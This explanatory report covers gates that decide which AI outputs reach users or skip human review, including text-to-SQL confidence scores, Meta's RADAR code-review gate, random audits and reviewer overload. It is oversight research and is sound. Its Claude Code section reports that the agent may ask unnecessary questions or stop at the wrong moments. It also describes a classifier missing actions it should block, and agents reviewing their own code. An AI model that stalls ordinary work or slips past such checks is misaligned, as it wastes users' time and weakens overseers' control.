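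On BIRD, GPT-5.1 answered 72.9% of the 1,515 labelled questions correctly. The score had an AUROC of 0.624, and the gate withheld 35.7% of the right answers and 43.7% of the wrong ones. The cap left 534 answers at exactly 0.59, and 70.4% of those were right, close to the overall rate. Most of the harm came from the rule on unsupported claims, because the system's prompt told the model to add comparisons and interpretation that the data often didn't support.

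The gate had done much better on a test with planted errors. Venkat and Anjali put eight kinds of error into correct answers, 60 of each. The gate withheld every error of the four kinds that fixed rules check for, and 70% to 90% of the kinds that depend on a judge. The designers had listed these kinds of error, but the model's real mistakes were often different.

The revised rule uses agreement as the score and lets the other checks only lower it. On Spider, this raised AUROC from 0.566 to 0.725. The counts show where the answers went:

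| Rule | Shown without warning | Shown with warning | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 459 right, 30 wrong | 5 right, 3 wrong | 446 right, 40 wrong |
| Revised rule | 692 right, 31 wrong | 138 right, 16 wrong | 80 right, 26 wrong |
| Agreement alone | 849 right, 40 wrong | 27 right, 7 wrong | 34 right, 26 wrong |

The revised rule shows users 233 more right answers without a warning and only one more wrong one. It also withholds 14 fewer wrong answers. Users now see 13 of those with a warning, so how well the rule works depends on whether they take warnings seriously.

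The extra checks held back 157 more right answers and nine more wrong ones than agreement alone. Venkat and Anjali conclude that the checks haven't yet proved worthwhile. But 5.4% of those 166 answers were wrong, and if a review takes two minutes and a missed error wastes 60, reviewing answers is worthwhile when more than 3.3% are wrong. The checks would therefore save time overall if somebody reviewed the answers and caught most of the errors. Nine errors are too few to be sure, and the researchers had to rebuild the system's prompts between fixing the rule and testing it.

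### Why the built-in judge ranked below agreement

The same system already had a judge, GPT-5 mini, which read every answer and listed the parts of the question, the parts that the answer covered and any problems it found. Venkat and Anjali turned this list into a score, but the score ranked answers worse than agreement did. Richardson had found that judges beat agreement, but his judges had a different task, deciding whether the query was right.

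Venkat and Anjali then asked GPT-5.1 directly for the probability that each answer was right. The table gives AUROC for both judges:

| Test | Judge that lists problems | Agreement | Judge asked for a probability | Average of agreement and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.578 | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.771 |
| BIRD, second run | 0.625 | 0.739 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| Spider | 0.625 | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.837 |

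Asking for a verdict probably explains much of the improvement. An answer can address every part of a question and still use the wrong column, and a correct answer can have several small flaws. But the new judge was also a stronger model, which may explain some of the improvement.

The result also depends on the labels. Another OpenAI model had labeled the answers as right or wrong, and it may share some of the judge's biases. When execution match was the label, the direct judge scored 0.605 on Spider, below agreement's 0.639. Richardson also used execution match but found that judges did better than agreement, on queries from a much weaker generator, so the two studies don't fully agree.

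Adding a second model family gave a more dependable gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and the researchers used its answer to break ties between answers with equal agreement. This raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. The gain was smaller with execution match.

### Meta's gate for code changes

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a gate called RADAR that lets some code changes into the company's products without a human reviewer. Meta built it because people could no longer keep up. In a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% and the amount of code in each by 106%, mostly because of AI agents. A change goes through these stages:

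1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. Mechanical edits that follow a fixed, approved rule skip the AI review.
2. It excludes sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law. An AI agent's changes qualify only if earlier changes made with the same instructions caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them.
3. A trained model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Only changes below a set percentile of risk continue.
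4. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. An approved change from an agent takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The author of a human-written change can release it at once and have it reviewed later, or not at all if it passes stricter criteria.

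The percentile in stage 3 is the gate's threshold. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the safest 20% of changes from most agents and the safest 50% from agents with a good record.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. During the rollout, Meta moved a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR now approves 60.3% of eligible changes. The changes RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate.

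### Why low incident rates don't show that skipping review is safe

RADAR selects changes because they look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer incidents than other changes even if people reviewed everything. Suppose that half of a million changes are low-risk, and that human review would have prevented half of the incidents they cause:

| | Incidents if people review everything | Incidents if low-risk changes skip review |
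|---|---|---|
| 500,000 low-risk changes | 10 | 20 |
| 500,000 other changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk rate relative to the others | 1/100 | 1/50 |

In this example, skipping review doubles the incidents among low-risk changes, but their incident rate is still one-fiftieth that of other changes, the same ratio Meta reports. The ratio alone can't show whether review would have helped.

Meta's risk model can by itself produce a large gap in incident rates between flagged and unflagged changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, regardless of who reviewed them.

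The published rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't release. They also combine the periods before and after the threshold changed, so they can't isolate the effect of the looser threshold.

There is some evidence on the effect of skipping review. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But they made this judgement in hindsight, and it leaves out faults that never caused an incident. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random or measure the value of the replaced reviews.

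Meta could test this by sending a random tenth of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results with the rest. Incidents may be too rare to show a difference, but the faults that reviewers find would show what RADAR lets through. The gate may be worthwhile even without proof that skipping human review is harmless, because median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed, and reviewers had more time for risky code.

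### Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent can make hundreds of small decisions before anyone sees a finished change, so some review has to happen during the task. Anthropic's Claude Code can stop to ask a question, and its users can approve each action, let it run or interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often each of these happened in late 2025 and early 2026.

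On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble.

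Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
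| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight stops was for a vague request, although many of the stops to choose between approaches may also have come from something the user left unsaid. About a third of the interruptions supplied a correction or missing information, and in some of these cases the agent probably should have asked.

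These figures count questions and interruptions, so they don't give the rate of misses or false alarms. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Mistakes that users don't notice aren't counted. People also seem to supervise complex tasks less. For agents that other companies built on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks.

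Cursor, a competing coding tool, puts a classifier between the agent and its actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without involving the user. The user is interrupted in about 7% of conversations in this mode. As with Claude Code, this low rate could mean that the agent rarely needs help or that the classifier misses many actions it should block.

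### What happens when reviewers get too much work

Any gate that sends outputs to people depends on how carefully they read them, and the workload is growing fast. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed code changes that wait for someone to accept them) a month on GitHub in June 2026.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common compared their reviews then and now:

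| Change since AI-written code | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing is more draining | 56% | 24% |
| The author can't explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| The code is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |

Most respondents had used AI to help with reviews, and 78% of those asked about its effect thought it had improved review quality. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because developers with long queues are more likely to try it. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who struggle with reviews may have been more willing to answer.

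*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard working paper by Chen and Stratton (2026), used activity records to compare 718 companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. In the August version, coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, but the researchers found no clear rise in finished work. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

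Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November update, which covers 655 companies. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%, with no significant change in bug reports. Active reviewing alone took 58.5% longer. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, so the average change grew by only about 6%, which can't explain much of the extra reviewing time.

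The typical reviewer in these companies therefore seems to read more carefully than before, though many people in the survey felt they read less carefully than they should. Both can be true if AI-written code takes more effort to check. Companies that pay for software to analyse their engineers' work may also be better organised than most.

Reviews in public projects show less care, though AI agents may not be the cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in projects without agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes in open-source AI projects, and that the rate was typically eight percentage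 points lower for AI-written changes. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, but the review rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents.

When people can't keep up with code review, companies turn to AI reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that set out to double the number of changes per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues, the review load rose equally fast, and AI review largely replaced human review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

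Reviewer overload affects where a team should set its threshold for flagging queries. Suppose an analyst reads 150 flagged queries, of which 70 are wrong, and catches 70% of the errors, or 49. The team then lowers the threshold and flags 300 queries, of which 85 are wrong. If the analyst now reads faster and catches only half of the errors, they find about 43, fewer than before despite reading twice as many queries. A team should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it sends them more work.

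### Auditing the outputs that nobody checked

Reviewers see what the gate stops, so a team soon learns how many of its alarms are false. The stopped outputs contain no information about misses. In the example with 1,000 queries, the analyst would never see the 30 wrong ones among the 850 delivered. Users rarely complain about silent errors, so the team needs a random sample of delivered outputs:

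1. Choose a period in which the generator, the detector and the threshold stayed the same.
2. Decide on the sample size, then draw that many delivered outputs at random. Every delivered output must have a chance of selection, including those with the safest scores.
3. Mix in some stopped outputs and hide all the scores, so that the reviewers don't know what the gate decided.
4. Have somebody who knows the data judge each output against the request, and ask the original user if the request has several readings.
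5. Calculate the share of sampled deliveries that were wrong, with an upper limit.

The share in step 5 estimates selective risk. If a share p of all delivered outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 outputs and a p of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A team that finds no errors in 300 can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of its delivered outputs are wrong. A handy approximation for this limit is 3/n. If the reviewers do find errors, the limit is higher:

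| Wrong outputs found | Upper limit, 100 sampled | Upper limit, 300 sampled | Upper limit, 1,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Checking 300 outputs at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about two hours a week for three months. The team shouldn't stop early just because the results look good, since the limits hold only for a sample size fixed in advance.

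The 1% limit applies to the share of delivered outputs that are wrong, so a gate can meet it and still miss many errors. With the improved generator from the first example, the detector misses six of 20 errors, or 30%, but those six are 0.7% of the 899 delivered queries, which is within the limit. To estimate recall, the team has to combine the audit results with the errors found among stopped outputs.

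A low overall figure can also hide a bad database. If only 15 of the 300 sampled queries use the finance database and none of them is wrong, the upper limit for that database is 18%. The team can sample more heavily where it expects trouble, as long as it weights the results. Suppose that 250 of the 850 delivered queries have scores near the threshold and 600 look very safe:

| Group | Delivered | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in group |
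|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 250 | 100 | 8 | 20 |
| Very safe scores | 600 | 60 | 1 | 10 |

The estimate is 30 wrong queries out of 850, or 3.5%. Dividing the nine errors by the 160 sampled queries would give 5.6%. The second row matters despite its low error rate because it contains the errors the detector misses, such as the query that finds two chemical sites instead of 213. The estimate of ten errors in that row is based on a single sampled error, so the true number could be much higher.

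Every limit assumes that reviewers recognise all the errors they see. If they catch only 70% of errors and find none in 300 outputs, the limit is 1.4% instead of 1%. A team can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by having two people judge some of the same outputs, or by adding outputs with known errors. These errors should be real past mistakes, because invented ones are easier to catch, as they were at Venkat and Anjali's gate.

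### Learning from users' answers

When a user answers a question or an analyst corrects a query, the system gains a labelled example. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, used such answers to train the generator itself. Their method uses MISP to ask about uncertain steps in a query, then learns from the answers:

1. If the user confirms or corrects a step, the result becomes a training example.
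2. If none of the options is right, the system leaves that step out of the training data.
3. The parser's own confident steps also become training examples, as if a person had confirmed them.
4. After a batch of questions, the parser trains on everything it has collected so far and starts again.

On WikiSQL, a parser that started with 10% of the training data came within two percentage points of one trained on full expert labels, using less than a tenth as many annotations. Step 3 makes this possible, because users answer too few questions to train a parser from their answers alone.

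Accepting confident steps without asking is also the main danger. Yao and colleagues prove that the gap to full expert labelling depends mostly on how often the parser accepts a wrong step because its confidence is high. Suppose the parser gives the sales manager's `COUNT(customer_id)` a probability of 0.6 and asks only when the probability is below 0.5. It doesn't ask, so the mistake enters the training data as a correct example. After retraining, the probability may be 0.8, and even a stricter threshold might no longer trigger a question.

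These parsers are long out of date, but the same thing can happen to any system that treats a lack of objection as approval. Yao and colleagues point out that users often can't confirm a result, because they wouldn't have asked if they knew the answer. A team should therefore record whether somebody checked each output or merely accepted it, and train only on the checked outputs.

Venkat and Anjali suggest using experts' approvals and corrections to set thresholds for each customer. That would give labels in the customer's own terms, but experts mostly see answers that the gate flagged or that somebody doubted. A threshold set on those alone would reflect an unusually difficult set. The random audit gives a fairer sample, and the team should keep part of it out of all training for testing the system.

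### Checking again after a model change

An audit applies to one combination of generator, detector and threshold. If the generator changes, the detector's probabilities may need to be recalibrated, and the old limit on delivered errors no longer holds.

Comparing two audits of 300 delivered outputs each can't reliably detect a moderate increase in errors. If the old model made three errors and the new one made six, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, a team would need to audit about 2,300 outputs from each model.

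Running both models on the same stored requests takes much less work. Suppose they return the same result for 1,900 of 2,000 requests. Each of those results is right for both models or wrong for both, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 100 requests, and people need to judge only those. The comparison doesn't reveal wrong results that both models return, so the team still needs a new random audit of what the gate delivers.

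The team should also keep the labelling method the same. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled their BIRD answers with a rebuilt version of the grading model, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, although the generator hadn't changed. This was partly because the two versions left out different answers. A team that updates its grader and generator together could easily mistake such a jump for an improvement in the generator, so it should have the new grader relabel some old outputs too.

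If a company using a percentile threshold like Meta's recalculates the percentiles on current changes, the safest half always qualifies, even when a new agent makes all the changes riskier. The approval rate would then stay about the same while the number of faults rose, but reading a random sample of the approved changes could reveal the problem.
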